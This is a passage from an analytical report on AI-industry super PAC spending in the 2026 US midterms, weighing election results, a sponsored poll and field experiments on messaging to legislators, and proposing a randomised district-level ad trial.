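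In competitive races, however, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White's count combines the two industries, so it doesn't show how AI money performed on its own.

Losses can also mislead. The AI super PACs made their biggest general-election bet on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future stepped in during the last weeks, when the seat already looked in danger. The money went to her because she was in trouble. J.L. Partners measured a national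 swing of 15 points toward the Democrats, which alone would have cut an 18-point lead to 3.

The New York primary in June isn't a clearer test. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but a single race can't show whether voters rejected AI regulation, Leading the Future ran better advertisements with less money, or people in upper Manhattan preferred another Democrat.

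Electing a candidate doesn't guarantee the policy that donors wanted, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What the three-state poll predicted

Before the election, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio about the AI industry's political spending. Roughly three-quarters of all respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives (Common Dreams, 2026). About 85% of respondents were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money on the midterms.

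The poll recorded what people said they intended to do, and its sponsor has a stake in the result. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Action, also founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the industry's candidates. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the super PAC spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates who lost.

Leading the Future backed 41 winning candidates. Most of Public First's candidates also won, and they would count as beneficiaries of AI money too, given the group's links to Anthropic. These results contradict a literal reading of the poll, which implies that nearly every candidate who benefited from AI money should lose.

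The results don't show that the money was harmless, however. A candidate heading for 60% of the vote in a two-person race can lose a tenth of her supporters to her opponent and still win with 54%. People who say "less likely" may also mean only that they would hesitate slightly before voting for their usual party. The question also told people who was paying, which an advertisement may not make obvious. For example, the Leading the Future affiliate that supported Graham is called American Mission.

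A better test would show voters the same two candidates and tell a random half that an AI company's president had helped fund one of them. If many of them switched to the other candidate, it would be worth the opposing campaign's money to tell everyone.

### Whether officials listen

A message can also reach lawmakers directly. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails offered a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

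*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about rivalry between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, which counts against the common advice to talk to politicians only about growth and China.

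This evidence is unusually good because it measured what real offices did. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a staff member may have done the clicking. Curiosity could also explain part of the gain, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to open than a think tank's home page. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was still a novelty, and the published examples don't include extinction or mass unemployment.

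Offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy and in states with more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions. The best target for an email would be a well-staffed legislature that hasn't yet dealt with AI, but by 2026 there are probably few of them.

Officials may also respond to what the public is talking about. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared the timing of public discussion of AI with that of messages from federal policymakers. Public discussion tended to come first only when it was about the economy, not when it was about ethics. This gives some support to leading with jobs, although both groups could have been reacting to the news, with the public reacting sooner.

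Politicians can also change position because they expect voters to punish them, whether or not voters would, so an advertising campaign could influence them without changing any votes. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, took this as a sign of public pressure but told Mills's webinar audience that he hadn't seen the governors' internal polling.

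Changing policy is harder in Congress because, as Leading the Future spokesman Jesse Hunt noted, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to stop a bill, and rewording a message doesn't remove that advantage.

### From opinion to action

Hoes and Gilardi, Johanna and Engagious recorded what people thought about AI or what they meant to do. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), an online experiment on climate change with about 6,000 participants, went further. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Others watched a short fictional story about activists whose campaign loosely resembled the law's history.

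Facts about the law barely strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens (0.07 standard deviations) and didn't make them more active. The story had a far larger effect on that belief (0.5 standard deviations), raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and led 54% more people to look up information about climate marches. Viewers seem to have needed to see someone like them succeed. The advertising group could copy this by using ten of its thirty seconds to show a person who called her representative and got a result, if it can find a true case.

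ControlAI counted 30,000 people who used its tools to contact lawmakers. This is evidence of real behaviour on AI, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have written anyway.

### A trial across districts

A field experiment comparing the jobs script, the extinction script and no advertisement could measure each script's effect on lawmakers if it randomised state legislative districts instead of television markets. There are thousands of state legislators, and they notice a few dozen calls. Lawmakers' behaviour has been tested this way before. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to measure how staff briefings and other information affect legislators' policy positions.

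Researchers would choose 300 districts in states whose legislatures are considering a bill on AI testing. They would group the districts by party and population, then randomly assign 100 to each of the three conditions. Both scripts would end with the same request to call about the bill. The group would buy streaming and social media advertisements by postcode, because a television signal covers many districts.

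The main outcome would be the number of calls and emails about AI that each office received over the next four weeks. Offices would agree in advance to share their totals and wouldn't know which group they were in. Staff would also note what each caller wanted. A phone number shown only in the advertisements would help check the offices' records but couldn't replace them, because people in districts without advertising would never see it.

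With 100 districts per group, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among similar districts were 8 contacts per office, that would be about three contacts per office. An effect on votes would be much harder to detect. If 30% of legislators in the districts without advertising supported the bill, about 49% would have to support it in the districts with advertising for the trial to reliably detect the difference. The researchers should still record votes, but should name contacts as the main outcome before they start.

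They should also survey a few hundred people in each group the day after the advertising ends and again a month later. Comparing the two surveys would show whether people forgot the script or had never noticed it. A week after the first advertisement, they could add a second one that makes the industry's case about China in a random half of the advertising districts. Some supporters would hate paying for that, but it would show whether the script still works after people hear the opposing argument.

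Showing a script eight times to 20,000 adults in each of 200 districts would take 32 million views. At $25 per thousand views, the advertising would cost $800,000, not including the surveys and the replies. That is less than half a percent of what campaigns spent on data-centre advertisements in the midterms.
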